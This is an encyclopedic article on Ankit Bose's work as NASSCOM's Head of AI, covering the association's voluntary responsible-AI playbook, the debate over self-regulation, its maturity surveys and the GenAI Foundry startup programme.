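# Ankit Bose: career and work as head of NASSCOM AI

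## Education, earlier career and the post at NASSCOM

Ankit Bose is Head of AI at the National Association of Software and Service Companies (NASSCOM, often written Nasscom), the trade association of India's technology industry. He held the post by October 2022, and NASSCOM still gave him that title in September 2026. NASSCOM AI, the part of the association he heads, publishes voluntary guidance for companies on the responsible use of AI and supports startups that build AI products. Indian newspapers quote Bose on how AI will affect the country's technology jobs.

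The post matters largely because of those jobs. India's technology companies earn much of their money by writing and maintaining software for clients abroad, and AI now does a growing share of that work. In November 2026 NASSCOM asked the government to fund an "AI Services Transformation and Innovation Scheme" in the 2027–28 national budget, for an initial three years. According to Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026), the association argued that generative and agentic AI are changing what clients want, how firms deliver technology work and how they charge for it.

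Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or code. *Large language Models (LLMs)* (2023), Deloitte's joint paper with NASSCOM, starts with the foundation model, a large deep-learning model that developers train in advance on vast amounts of data. A large language model is a foundation model trained on text. It learns statistical patterns in how words and phrases go together and uses them to produce new text.

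Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Where a generative system might draft a reply to a customer's complaint, an agentic one might also look up the order, check it against the refund policy and issue the refund. Outsourcing firms sell a lot of this kind of work, and NASSCOM now holds a conference on agentic AI, the Agentic AI Confluence. Nasscom (2025) urged businesses to go beyond pilot projects when it announced the 2025 edition.

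A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and is expensive to train. A model can lose the label within a year as newer models surpass it. Responsible AI means building and using AI in ways that identify and reduce risks such as bias, privacy violations and unsafe output. It applies to frontier models and also to small ones, such as a model a bank uses to sort loan applications.

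### NASSCOM and its AI team

In *End the AI hype and get deploying, says India's NASSCOM President*, an interview for the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES Asia, Chen called NASSCOM the largest non-governmental trade association in India's technology sector. Nasscom (2026) called itself "the voice of India's $315 billion technology industry" in the programme for its July 2026 People Summit.

Company executives hold NASSCOM's senior elected posts. Business Today's *Nasscom names Fractal co-founder Srikanth Velamakanni as Chairperson* (2026) reported that Velamakanni, who heads the Indian AI company Fractal, succeeded Sindhu Gangadharan as chair in April 2026. Gangadharan runs the Indian laboratories of the German software firm SAP, and the new vice chair, Kishor Patil, leads the Indian software company KPIT. So both Indian and foreign-owned firms take part in governing NASSCOM, and the companies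 whose AI practices Bose's team tries to improve also govern the association he works for. Fractal, for example, was one of NASSCOM's partners in the Responsible AI Hub, its unit for guidance on responsible AI, when the association launched it in 2022, according to Gupta in *Industry body Nasscom launches responsible AI hub and resource kit*.

An undated Nasscom job advertisement, *Deputy Director*, gives the clearest view of how NASSCOM AI divides its work. The association sought a technical manager for responsible AI with at least seven to ten years' experience, who would work closely with a Responsible AI Lead and the Head of AI. The manager would write technical guides and tools for Indian enterprises and startups, run workshops and training, and find partners in business, universities and government. The same manager would also research Indian and foreign regulation and prepare reports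 and briefings, duties listed under "Policy Advisory and Advocacy".

At least two directors work on AI at NASSCOM alongside Bose. Nasscom (2026) lists M Chockalingam, a speaker at the July 2026 People Summit, as Director - Technology, Research and Responsible AI. This may be the post that the advertisement called Responsible AI Lead, though no source connects the two. Praveen Mokkapati, Director - AI, handles relations with state governments, including Telangana, Odisha, Tamil Nadu and Rajasthan, on uses of AI from policing to forestry. Mokkapati is also the "driving force" behind the GenAI Foundry, NASSCOM's programme for generative AI startups, according to *Praveen Mokkapati*, a speaker profile by the conference organiser ET Edge.

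Such profiles are a poor guide to rank because each makes its subject sound like the person in charge. In theirs, Mokkapati "steers the AI charter" at NASSCOM, Bose "spearheads the AI vertical", and a third colleague, Snehanshu Mitra, "leads the AI initiatives". The advertisement is better evidence that the Head of AI is the senior post, since NASSCOM wrote it to tell applicants whom they would be working with.

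### Education and earlier career

Almost all public information about Bose's life before NASSCOM comes from one short biography. The fullest version is *Ankit Bose*, a speaker page from Foundry, which publishes *CIO* magazine and runs conferences for corporate technology heads. According to that page, Bose has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Mumbai University and "a postgraduate degree in AI-ML" (AI and machine learning) from the University of Texas at Austin. The page does not give the year of either degree or the exact title of the Texas award, which could be a master's degree or a shorter postgraduate programme.

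According to his biography, Bose has "over 20 years of expertise" and has held engineering, consulting and strategy roles on more than one continent. His work has covered government, utilities, telecoms, retail and manufacturing, but the biography does not specify whether he worked inside such organisations or served them as an outside consultant. It also mentions a drive to develop new business units, which suggests commercial as well as technical work, but it names no products, projects or clients.

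Analytics India Magazine published the same biography almost word for word on an undated speaker page. NASSCOM used the career summary, without the paragraph on education, in the programme for RICON, its conference on responsible AI, in November 2024 (Nasscom, 2024). The three publishers therefore count as a single source, and the text probably came from Bose or from NASSCOM. The tone also suggests this, since the biography says that friends and colleagues know Bose as "a futurist and visionary", that he has "a deep passion for all nerdy things", and that he recommends yoga. Conference organisers rarely check such material. This is no reason to doubt the two degrees, but no independent source has confirmed them.

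If the RICON programme is right that Bose had more than 20 years' experience in November 2024, he started working in 2004 or earlier. That was at least about 18 years before the first public mention of him at NASSCOM.

No version of the biography names an employer from those years, although NASSCOM has published fuller accounts of other staff. Nasscom's *Snehanshu Mitra*, for example, lists Vodafone Shared Services, Zyme, Dell Global Analytics and Accenture as Mitra's previous workplaces. Searches found no LinkedIn profile or appointment notice that identifies Bose's earlier employers.

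### Appointment as Head of AI

The earliest evidence of Bose in the post is the web page for the launch of the Responsible AI Hub in October 2022. Nasscom listed him there as a speaker with the title "Head of AI", alongside its president at the time, Debjani Ghosh, and speakers from Microsoft, Meta, IBM Research and Deloitte. The page does not show when he started, which could have been weeks or years earlier.

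The page also leaves it largely unclear how Bose's job related to Mitra's. For a time Mitra headed a separate unit, the Centre of Excellence for Data Science and AI. NASSCOM set it up in Bengaluru, the capital of Karnataka, with the state government to encourage new work in AI and data science, as Business Standard's *Nasscom opens centre for data science, AI in Bengaluru* reported. Nasscom's *Centre of Excellence for Data Science & Artificial Intelligence* describes the centre as an initiative of the Karnataka government, "powered by" the association. Mitra also ran the Telangana AI Mission, a partnership with that neighbouring state's government.

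Most likely, Mitra ran programmes that NASSCOM shared with state governments, while Bose led the association's own AI team. Nasscom's *Investment and IP Creation in Generative AI Startups* (2023), the report of a June 2023 industry roundtable in Bengaluru, fits this reading because it lists NASSCOM AI as the host and, separately, the Telangana AI Mission as a collaborator. No source establishes whether Mitra reported to Bose. Mitra's claim to lead NASSCOM's AI initiatives comes from an undated page and may describe a period before Bose arrived, in which case the two accounts do not conflict.

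Bose may since have taken over the centre. ET Edge's *Speakers* (2025), for its AI summit that year, lists him as "Head of AI & CEO for center of excellence data science & AI". ET Edge's *From India to the world* gives the same title for the following year's summit, but its list of speakers repeats much of the 2025 one and so adds little evidence. NASSCOM's own event listings from 2026 give his title only as Head of AI. The longer title comes from ET Edge alone, though a conference organiser is unlikely to have invented one so specific, and Bose or his office may well have supplied it.

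### Speaking record

Since 2022 much of Bose's public activity has been at conferences, where he often gives opening remarks or moderates. Nasscom (2024) scheduled him for ten minutes of welcome remarks at RICON in 2024. In September 2025 he had a twenty-minute slot at the CIO 100 conference on how chief information officers can get measurable gains in efficiency and profit from AI. A month later Business Today's *Can India lead the global AI race?* (2025) included him in the line-up for the magazine's summit, along with executives from Intel, Microsoft and the investment firms Prosus and Lightspeed.

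Most of these entries come from programmes, which record what an organiser planned. The evidence is firmer for the AI Impact Summit, the international meeting India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. HCLSoftware (2026), whose chief product officer Kalyan Kumar was on the panel, listed Bose as moderator of NASSCOM's session on sovereign AI, meaning a country's capacity to build and run AI with computing power and data it controls. Digital Watch's *India's AI Future Sovereign Infrastructure and Innovation at Scale* is a written record of what seems to be the same session, since the subject and several of the speakers match, though the titles differ slightly. It includes contributions from both Kumar and Bose.

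Bose also spoke to reporters at the summit. On 17 February, Rediff's *AI provides huge opportunities to Indian firms; won't hurt business* (2026) reported his comments on AI and employment. The Pioneer ran the same story as *AI gives opportunities to Indian firms*, which specified that he had spoken to the news agency PTI on the sidelines of a session. After the summit, Deccan Chronicle published a longer interview, *AI Transitioning Jobs, Not Eliminating Them*, which again identified him as Head of AI.

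The 2026 ET Edge summit is the weakest entry in the record because its list of speakers is recycled. KPMG's *ET Edge AI Summit* (2026) places the event in June but does not show that Bose attended.

| Date | Event | Bose's role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Launch of the Responsible AI Hub | Speaker | Event page, Nasscom |
| 21 November 2024 | RICON, New Delhi | Welcome remarks | Programme, Nasscom |
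| 2025 | ET Edge AI Summit | Speaker and moderator | Speaker list, ET Edge |
| 19 September 2025 | CIO 100 Awards & Conference India | Talk, "The CIO Agenda: Balancing AI and RoI" | Speaker page, Foundry |
| Late 2025 | BT AI Summit | Speaker | Advance line-up, Business Today |
| 17 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Comments to the press | News reports, Rediff and The Pioneer |
| 20 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Moderator, panel on sovereign AI | Listing, HCLSoftware; probable session record, Digital Watch |
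| June 2026 | ET Edge AI Summit | Speaker | Speaker list, ET Edge |
| 24 September 2026 | Agentic AI Confluence, Bengaluru | Speaker, "leadership dialogue" | Programme, Nasscom (2026) |

The latest confirmation that Bose holds the post is the Bengaluru programme, which listed him as NASSCOM's Head of AI on 24 September 2026. The five-minute session was to cover AI in India and the world, the move from single applications to connected systems, adoption by large companies, talent, and the future of governance, though the programme does not confirm that he spoke. No report of a successor or a new job had surfaced by early December.

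## Voluntary guidance on responsible AI

NASSCOM has published voluntary guidance on the risks of AI since October 2022, when it launched the Responsible AI Hub and a Resource Kit for companies. It released guidelines for generative AI in June 2023 and a playbook for developers in November 2024. The evidence of Bose's own involvement is clearest for the playbook.

### From the Resource Kit to the playbook

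NASSCOM describes the kit as an openly accessible collection of "self-regulation guidance and tools". *The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India* (Shekhar and Mithal, 2024) dates one component, the Responsible AI Architect's Guide, to 11 October 2022. The guide's topics include finding and reducing bias in data and designing a prototype. The playbook dates another component, a tool for identifying and assessing risks, to exactly a year later, so either NASSCOM added it later or one of the years is wrong. Bose spoke at the launch event, but his part in producing the kit is unclear.

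NASSCOM released its generative AI guidelines on 5 June 2023. It wanted them to build agreement on the obligations of people who develop and use AI, according to MediaNama (2023). Frontline reported that the association had consulted researchers and practitioners from universities, industry and civil society. Ashish Aggarwal, NASSCOM's head of public policy, explained the guidelines in an interview with Lele for Business Standard, calling them the first industry-led attempt at common standards for the technology. Bose's part in writing them is unclear.

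The playbook credits four people with "direction and oversight": Bose, NASSCOM's chief strategy officer Sangeeta Gupta, and Pravin Anand and Ajai Garg of the law firm Anand and Anand. Raj Shekhar of NASSCOM and Vibhav Mithal of the law firm led the research and drafting, with help from two junior colleagues. Shekhar was then Responsible AI Lead, the post that NASSCOM's job advertisement placed alongside the Head of AI.

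Nearly 60 outside experts and NASSCOM staff commented on the text. Most of the outside experts worked for companies, including Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys, Microsoft and Flipkart. One of them was head of public policy for India at Amazon's cloud business. A few others came from universities and civil society groups such as the Centre for Internet and Society.

NASSCOM launched the playbook at the first RICON (Confluence for Responsible Intelligence). The press release that followed (Nasscom, 2024) paraphrases Bose without quoting him. It reports that he stressed that the playbook continued the Hub's existing work with companies, which gives little indication of what he thought of its contents.

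### How the playbook works

The playbook has three guides, one for each type of AI a developer might build. The first covers discriminative models, which sort data into classes or predict an outcome, as when a bank's model separates likely defaulters from other borrowers. The second covers generative models, and the third covers applications, which are software built on either or both kinds of model. A startup that builds a legal chatbot on another company's language model would mainly need the third guide.

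Each guide covers four stages of a product's life, from the first idea to maintenance after release. For each stage it lists risks, and for each risk it gives "prompts", or short instructions for reducing it. Some prompts point to outside tools, such as Meta's software for detecting harmful output. The generative AI guide lists twelve risks.

| Stage | Risks in the generative AI guide |
|---|---|
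| Conception | The model does not suit its purpose; nobody is clearly accountable for it |
| Collecting and using data | Breach of privacy law; biased, dangerous or illegal output; unauthorised use of other data; a data breach |
| Design, development and testing | Misuse of another company's model; misuse of outside or AI-generated code; weak security and robustness; lack of transparency |
| Deployment, monitoring and maintenance | Uncontrolled release; unintended or malicious use by others |

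Under the prompts for privacy risk, a developer who wants to train a generative model on a company's customer support chats, for example, would first ask experts whether the names, addresses and complaints in them count as publicly available personal data under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. If they do, the Act does not apply, though the developer should still verify and record where the data came from. The Act does not define "publicly available", so this step can require legal judgement, but private support chats are unlikely to qualify under any reading.

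Next, the developer checks whether training the model is a "legitimate use" under the Act, which would remove the need for consent. If it is not, the company must ask customers for consent. Its notice should explain what data it is collecting, why and how, and how a customer can withdraw consent or complain. Consent covers only the stated purpose, so a customer who agreed to share an address for a delivery has not agreed to its use in training a model.

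The company's duties continue after training. It should correct data on request and erase it once it has served its purpose. If a customer withdraws consent, the company should stop using that person's data and delete it, unless another law requires the company to keep it. This is difficult with generative AI because deleting a chat does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it, and that influence is spread across the whole model. When developers face this problem, Shekhar and Mithal tell them to "register your constraints" for internal risk assessment or an outside audit. A company that cannot erase the data can follow the playbook by recording the problem, but the Act still applies.

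Some of the playbook's guidance, though voluntary, explains duties that companies already have by law, as most of the privacy prompts do. Other prompts go further, including those to attack a model deliberately to find its weaknesses (red teaming), to keep a way of shutting it down, to release it first to a small group and to label its output as AI-generated. These technical prompts add the most to what a careful company lawyer would already advise, and companies are also freest to ignore them.

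Shekhar and Mithal call the framework voluntary, warn that it is not exhaustive for any type of model or application, and tell developers not to read the prompts rigidly. They also accept that some prompts will not suit everyone. The developer of an open-source model may have no way to monitor it after release, and the developer of a model with very wide uses may be unable to foresee them all. The second exception is large because it covers the general-purpose models on which many Indian applications depend.

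The playbook also does not assign responsibility. If a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the fault might lie with the company that trained the model, the startup that adapted it or the hospital that deployed it. Shekhar and Mithal say the playbook should not be used to divide safety duties among such parties. They ask each developer to settle roles through contracts, but a small startup has little power to negotiate terms with the supplier of a frontier model.

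### The argument over self-regulation

Self-regulation means that companies adopt rules or standards voluntarily, without legal enforcement. Nasscom's biography of Bose for RICON credits him with "advocating for self-governance". That phrase leaves unclear whether he wants voluntary rules instead of legislation or alongside it, and searches found no direct quotation from him on AI regulation.

Other NASSCOM officials have been more direct. Debjani Ghosh, then NASSCOM's president, argued in February 2024 that a "massive debate of regulation" was distracting people from putting AI to use. CIOTechOutlook's *Overemphasis on Regulation Could Impede India's AI Growth* also quoted her as saying that "none of us know what to regulate" because the technology keeps changing. Her successor, Rajesh Nambiar, put more weight on safeguards at RICON in January 2026, warning that rapid deployment had made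 responsibility and trust an immediate need, according to Padmanabhan's *AI is now a foundation of governance and growth* (2026). Working for the same association does not mean that Bose shares either position.

A month after Ghosh's remarks, the government issued an advisory, effective immediately, telling companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models in India. After sharp criticism, it replaced the advisory with a new one (Carnegie India, 2024).

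Amlan Mohanty, a lawyer who used to lead public policy for Google in India, set out the case for self-regulation in a 2025 paper for the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras. The argument is that companies know their own products better than officials do and can revise a voluntary code faster than a parliament can amend a law. Regulators can then concentrate on the most dangerous uses, and the record of voluntary codes gives them evidence of where they need binding rules. Mohanty interviewed more than a dozen anonymous experts for the paper, and disclosed that he consults for organisations that could benefit from the findings.

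The paper also records objections from civil society groups, who told Mohanty that self-regulation serves companies' own interests and is unlikely to stop harmful behaviour because nobody holds companies to account. They pointed to companies' existing failures in handling personal data and dealing with bias against marginalised groups. Many saw some use for voluntary codes, but only alongside binding rules. Mohanty himself expects threats such as AI-assisted chemical or biological weapons to need binding rules.

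Even supporters see a problem with incentives, because a company that tests its model thoroughly pays for the work and may release its product later than a competitor that does not. Mohanty concludes that self-regulation is unlikely to succeed unless the government makes it worthwhile, for example by giving companies that adopt a code preference for public contracts and grants. He also suggests that companies publish transparency reports and undergo voluntary audits so that outsiders can check whether they keep their promises. Industry interviewees complained of "commitment fatigue" from the number of codes they already face.

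By these standards the playbook is weak. Companies do not sign up to it or report to NASSCOM on how they use it, and they lose nothing by ignoring it. It does have official approval, since Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) and head of the IndiaAI Mission, wrote the foreword. Mohanty thinks such endorsement can help a voluntary code spread. However, a foreword gives companies much less incentive to follow the playbook than a government contract would.

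In November 2025 the government adopted much of the same approach for the whole country. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) make recommendations on six subjects: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability and institutions. They give strategic oversight to a new AI Governance Group, supported by an expert committee, and leave technical testing and safety research to an AI Safety Institute. Existing regulators for sectors such as finance continue to lead enforcement. EY's *AI governance guidelines*, a consultancy's analysis, noted that a planned national database of AI incidents would not add to companies' compliance burden.

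NASSCOM claimed much of the credit for the guidelines. The Week's *AI Governance Guidelines balanced innovation-centred Nasscom* (2025) reported that NASSCOM called them a version of the model that industry, "led by Nasscom", had "consistently proposed". Lokmat Times' *India's AI guidelines favour coordination over control* reported the stronger claim that the government nearly repeated NASSCOM's own words when it said India needs no separate AI law "at this stage".

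The similarity does not prove that NASSCOM persuaded officials, who may already have agreed with it. Carnegie India had noted a year earlier that MeitY favoured a "light touch", and a ministry report of January 2025 had recommended voluntary commitments. There is no record of whether Bose took part in NASSCOM's lobbying.

### What the surveys measure

NASSCOM has twice asked companies to rate how developed their responsible AI practices are. For *The State of Responsible AI in India 2023*, it surveyed 535 senior executives in October and November 2023. It recruited them through an open online call and at its own events, so their companies were probably more interested in the subject than most. Each executive chose one of four descriptions: mature practices and policies, formal steps begun, basic awareness without a strategy, or no practices.

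The second survey took place in October and November 2025, and NASSCOM released the results at RICON in January 2026. The survey covered 574 executives, according to Analytics India Magazine's *60% AI-ready Firms Mature on Responsible AI, Gaps Persist*. The 2025 figures below come from press coverage, including The Tribune's *30% Indian businesses have responsible AI practices*. The articles agree, but they all appear to draw on the same NASSCOM announcement, so they do not confirm it independently.

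| Measure | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mature practices, all companies | 29% | 30% |
| Formal steps begun (2023) or formal frameworks under way (2025) | about 31% | 45% |
| Mature practices, large firms | 43% | 46% |
| Mature practices, small and medium firms | 28% | 20% |
| Mature practices, startups | 19% | 16% |
| Mature practices, banking and finance | 38% | 35% |
| Mature practices, healthcare | 21% | 18% |
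| Ethics board or committee, among mature companies | 55% | 65% |

CIO&Leader's *Indian Companies Race Ahead in Responsible AI* called the 2025 results a "marked improvement from 2023". This is fair for companies in the middle of the scale. The share that had begun formal steps was roughly 30% in NASSCOM's 2023 summary, or 31% when calculated from its breakdown by company size, and it rose to 45% in 2025. The share with no formal steps fell from about 40% to 25%. However, the wording put to executives may have changed from "begun formal steps" to the stricter "actively implementing formal frameworks", in which case the real rise was larger.

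The share of firms with mature practices rose by only one point, to 30% in the 2025 survey, most likely because large firms, which report the highest maturity, made up more of the sample than in 2023. The 2023 sample had 206 large firms, 64 small and medium ones and 265 startups. Applying the 2025 rates to those numbers gives about 95 mature large firms, 13 small and medium ones and 42 startups. That is 150 out of 535, or 28%, slightly below the 2023 figure.

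The changes within each group are also too small to support firm conclusions. The fall from 28% to 20% among small and medium firms amounts to about five companies in a group of 64. The samples do not show that smaller firms got worse, but large firms were more than twice as likely as startups to report mature practices in both years. In 2023 startups named a shortage of skilled staff as their biggest obstacle, and free written guidance only partly helps with that.

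Some headlines featured a figure of 60%. This is the share with mature practices among companies already confident that they can scale up AI responsibly, and such companies would naturally rate their practices highly. An AI-drafted summary above Analytics India Magazine's article wrongly applies the figure to all Indian firms.

The 2025 answers are more useful for identifying what the playbook lacks. Executives most often reported hallucinations (56%), in which a model presents false information as fact. The generative AI guide covers inaccurate output in a single prompt, under security and robustness. Thirty-five percent of executives reported a lack of explainability, meaning that they could not explain why a system produced a given result. The guides for discriminative models and applications list this as a risk, but the generative AI guide does not. Nearly half of the mature companies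 thought their existing frameworks could handle agentic AI, for which the playbook has no separate guide.

Neither survey can show whether NASSCOM's guidance changed what companies do. The 2023 questions drew on the Resource Kit and the generative AI guidelines, but the published results do not compare companies that used them with companies that did not. Executives also had reasons to rate their own companies favourably, and NASSCOM did not report checking their answers. The guidance could also lower scores, because a startup that reads the playbook may realise how much it has left undone. For a better test, an auditor could take the records that Shekhar and Mithal ask developers to keep, such as red-teaming results and monitoring logs, and compare them between companies that adopted the playbook and similar companies that did not.

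## The GenAI Foundry for startups

In both of NASSCOM's surveys, startups were less likely than large companies to report mature responsible AI practices. NASSCOM supports some startups directly through the GenAI Foundry. At the Foundry's launch in October 2023, NASSCOM quoted its president, Debjani Ghosh, who said generative AI startups needed computing power at scale and "patient capital", meaning money from investors willing to wait years for a return. Bose has been among those speaking publicly for the Foundry since 2024, when NASSCOM quoted him on the second group of startups.

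### What the programme offers

The Foundry lasts twelve months. According to Indian Startup News' *Nasscom selects 26 Indian startups to unlock generative AI potential*, startups spend the first half in boot camps and mentoring sessions with industry experts. They also get access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Large companies present their own business problems and offer paid proofs of concept, which are small trials of a product before a client commits to buying it. For example, a startup with a voice assistant might run it on one bank's calls for a few weeks. The bank risks little, and the startup earns some money and gains a customer it can mention to other banks.

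Partners provide most of the support that a startup could not easily get alone. More than 30 organisations joined for the first cohort, including Microsoft, Samsung's research institute in Bengaluru and the investment firm Anthill Ventures. The Telangana government offered startups the chance to work on public projects. E2E Networks, an Indian company that rents out GPUs, promised infrastructure and credits, according to IT Voice's *E2E Networks Ltd. Collaborates with NASSCOM to Empower Inaugural Cohort*. By September 2024, NASSCOM counted nearly 60 partners.

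That month another Indian cloud company, Yotta (2024), offered Foundry startups up to $200,000 each in credits to use its Nvidia chips, along with mentoring and technical support. The startups NASSCOM selected a week later had raised $750,000 each on average, so the largest credit equaled more than a quarter of that. Credits are less flexible than cash, though, and they can also help Yotta win customers, since a startup that builds its product on Yotta's cloud may keep paying for it after the credits run out.

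### How NASSCOM chooses startups

NASSCOM has announced three cohorts. Telangana Today reported the first on 19 October 2023 in *Nasscom selects 26 Indian startups to unlock generative AI potential* (2023), and Lokmat Times reported the second eleven months later in *Nasscom to nurture 37 homegrown GenAI startups in 2nd cohort* (2024).

| Announced | Startups selected | Applicants | Average funding before joining |
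|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 26 | Over 70 | $500,000 |
| September 2024 | 37 | Over 130 | $750,000 |
| August 2025 | 37 (or 39) | Not stated | Not stated |

The size of the third cohort is slightly uncertain because Nasscom (2025) put 37 in the headline of its press release and 39 in the first sentence. IANS's *Nasscom selects 37 startups for 3rd cohort of GenAI Foundry Programme* and Entrepreneur India's *Nasscom Selects 37 Startups for Third Cohort of GenAI Foundry Program* both used 37. Either way, the Foundry has taken about 100 startups.

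The Foundry accepted up to 37% of applicants to its first cohort and up to 28% to its second. Google's 2026 Indian accelerator accepted less than 1%, choosing 20 startups from about 2,500 applications. The Foundry had far fewer startups to draw on at first. NASSCOM counted just over 66 generative AI startups in India in the first half of 2023 and more than 240 a year later, according to *India's GenAI Startups Attract Cumulative Funding of over $750 Million Since 2023* (Baruah, 2024). The first round therefore drew about as many applicants as NASSCOM had counted startups a few months earlier. By mid-2025 the count had passed 890, and a cohort of 37 equalled about 4% of it.

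Partners helped choose the first cohort. E2E Networks said it and more than 30 other organisations had played "a vital role" in the selection. Involving partners is useful because a company that picks a startup has a reason to give it a trial, but it probably also favours startups that investors and large clients already like.

NASSCOM's announcements do not explain how it scored applicants. The closest thing to published criteria is Yotta's *Application Process* for its credits programme. The criteria cover the product's originality and market potential, the team, and the fit with the programme's AI focus. Applicants submit a business plan and financial projections. Startups outside NASSCOM's programmes could also apply for the credits, and those that Yotta accepted would become members of either the Foundry or NASSCOM's separate programme for "deep tech" startups, which work on advanced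 science and engineering. Some companies may therefore have joined the Foundry without competing for a place in a cohort.

### The reported results

When the Foundry began, some of its investor partners committed to investing up to $25 million in the most promising startups. In August 2025 Nasscom described the same $25 million as "soft" commitments, which are expressions of interest that do not bind the investor. Nasscom did not report how much those investors had paid out.

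NASSCOM said that startups in the first two cohorts had together raised $15 million, or about $238,000 for each of the 63 companies. But Lokmat Times had reported the same total eleven months earlier, in September 2024, on the day NASSCOM announced the second cohort, when only the first 26 startups had been through any of the programme. It is much more likely that NASSCOM reused the old number than that the 37 newcomers raised nothing in the following year, because the count of "over 40" patents and the first cohort's growth figures also appeared in both announcements.

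If the $15 million belongs to the first cohort alone, it comes to about $577,000 per startup. It is unclear from NASSCOM's wording when the startups raised it. The 26 companies had already raised an average of half a million dollars each before joining the Foundry, or about $13 million in all. If the $15 million is everything they had ever raised, only about $2 million of it came after they joined. If it counts only money raised after they joined, they more than doubled their funding in a year.

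However, the figure cannot be the lifetime total for both cohorts, because the second cohort alone had raised almost twice as much, nearly $28 million, before it joined.

NASSCOM's forecast did not change much either. In September 2024 it expected startups to raise more than $2 million each on average, and in August 2025 it expected $2 million each "in subsequent rounds". At $2 million each, the first cohort alone would raise about $52 million. If most of those rounds had closed by August 2025, NASSCOM would presumably have announced a total well above $15 million.

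NASSCOM said the first cohort's business nearly doubled in a year and its headcount rose by half, but did not specify whether "business" meant revenue, customers or something else. Many of the startups would probably have grown without the Foundry, since a two-year-old company with few customers can double more easily than an established one, and the whole sector was growing fast. Baruah reported that the share of Indian generative AI startups earning revenue rose from 22% in the first half of 2023 to 75% a year later.

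To estimate the programme's effect, NASSCOM would need to know how similar startups fared outside it. It could start with the applicants it turned down, more than 44 in 2023 and more than 93 in 2024. It would do best to compare startups that narrowly got in with those that narrowly missed out, because the selectors thought them about equally promising. The groups would be small, so one large investment could distort an average, and NASSCOM would also have to track companies that closed. It would need the same comparison for patents. The "over 40" are patent applications, which a patent office may reject, and a startup may have begun the underlying work before it joined.

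Overlap between programmes makes it even harder to assign credit. OnFinance, from the Foundry's second cohort, also won a place in Google's accelerator, according to Entrepreneur India's *Proxgy, OnFinance Among 20 Startups in Google’s 2026 India Accelerator* (2026). If OnFinance's sales rise next year, both programmes could count it as a success.

NASSCOM also reported more than 530 "touchpoints" with investors and companies, or about eight for each startup in the first two cohorts, but a touchpoint could be anything from an introduction to a contract. The *Top 100 AI Startups Report* (2026) by Indiaspora, a network of Indian diaspora leaders, put sales cycles for AI startups selling to large companies at nine to 18 months, so a startup could finish the Foundry before signing a customer it met in the first week.

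The third cohort's twelve months should have ended around August 2026. Searches found no reported results from it and no fourth cohort by early December, although NASSCOM had announced a new cohort every late summer or autumn since 2023. NASSCOM was still running other startup schemes, including its Emerge 50 awards for deep tech, whose winners it named in August 2026 (Prokerala, *AI, machine learning emerge as top technologies*, 2026).

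### From copilots to agents

In the announcement of the third cohort, Bose said India was "no longer building mere copilots" and had moved on to autonomous systems that decide and act. A copilot is an AI assistant that makes suggestions for a person to accept or reject.

The cohort only partly fits this description. NASSCOM sorted the startups into five fields and called three of these fields "copilots": one for recruitment and staff, one for finance, and one for office workflows and company knowledge. The other two were defence and physical autonomy, and AI security and trust. Some of the copilots may have been agents sold under a more familiar name, but the announcement does not describe individual products.

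A day later NASSCOM published a more cautious account in its annual report on the sector. *India’s GenAI Startup Ecosystem Accelerates, but Funding and Infrastructure Gaps Persist* (2025) called agentic AI a "new frontier" and an area where Indian startups could lead. More than 83% of the startups built applications. The summary of findings, *India Generative AI Startup Landscape 2025* (2025), said that cautious investors and a lack of patient funding had kept many of them building simple applications and limited deeper research. These findings are hard to reconcile with Bose's statement that India was "leading the design" of agentic systems.

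India had about a fifth of the world's generative AI startups (890 of roughly 4,500), but they had raised less than 2% of the money invested worldwide ($990 million of $54 billion). The summary makes clear that the $990 million is a running total, although the press release could give the impression that the startups raised it in six months. The average raised per startup fell from about $3.1 million in mid-2024 to $1.1 million a year later, mostly because the number of startups grew far faster than the money.

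Founders named the cost of infrastructure as their biggest obstacle to growth, ahead of the shortage of skilled staff, and 58% had no sustainable plan for obtaining computing power. Agents can raise these costs because startups pay for each call to a model. A chatbot may answer a question with one call, whereas an agent may need dozens to plan a task, use other software and check the result. The Foundry's credits help with these costs until they run out.

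Thirty percent of startups also had no active partnerships, which is a good reason for the Foundry to focus on introductions. Sixty-three percent had changed their business model or focus within the past year, so a startup that NASSCOM selects for one product may be selling a different one a year later.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that Bose was right about the direction. In *Announcing the 2026 cohort of Google for Startups Accelerator*, Google's Farish CV (2026) wrote that startups were moving rapidly from language models to agentic systems, and Indiaspora listed autonomous agents for businesses among the main areas for investment. However, accelerators and startup networks have an interest in describing the field as advanced. According to NASSCOM figures in Prokerala's *AI to expand, not reduce role of India's IT services sector* (2026), among India's established technology service companies,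 about 85% of providers had agentic platforms by June 2026, but only about a quarter of companies had moved AI projects from pilots into regular use.

A responsible AI requirement would matter more for these startups than for makers of copilots, because a system that acts without approval can do more damage when it fails. The Foundry's public announcements do not mention such a requirement, either as a condition of entry or as part of the support, and Yotta's criteria do not include one. Google, by contrast, advertised guidance on "human-centered and responsible AI" as part of an Indian accelerator. The Foundry's mentors may cover the subject without NASSCOM advertising it. The third cohort did include startups working on AI security and trust, though selling security products does not mean that a startup meets a responsible AI standard itself.

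NASSCOM had published a suitable standard, the Developer's Playbook, nine months before it announced the third cohort. It could have asked each startup to work through the relevant guide during the programme and keep the records. Bose said in 2026 that responsible development "must remain central" as startups grow.

### Outreach to other industries

Startups that sell to businesses need customers who know how to use AI, and many potential customers are outside the technology industry. Bose said in a 2026 Deccan Chronicle interview, *Returns On AI Investments Will Begin To Emerge Steadily As Adoption Deepens*, that NASSCOM had begun an initiative for non-technology companies in 2024. It reached about 500 senior executives in 11 or 12 cities and aimed to make them more aware of AI and readier to use it.

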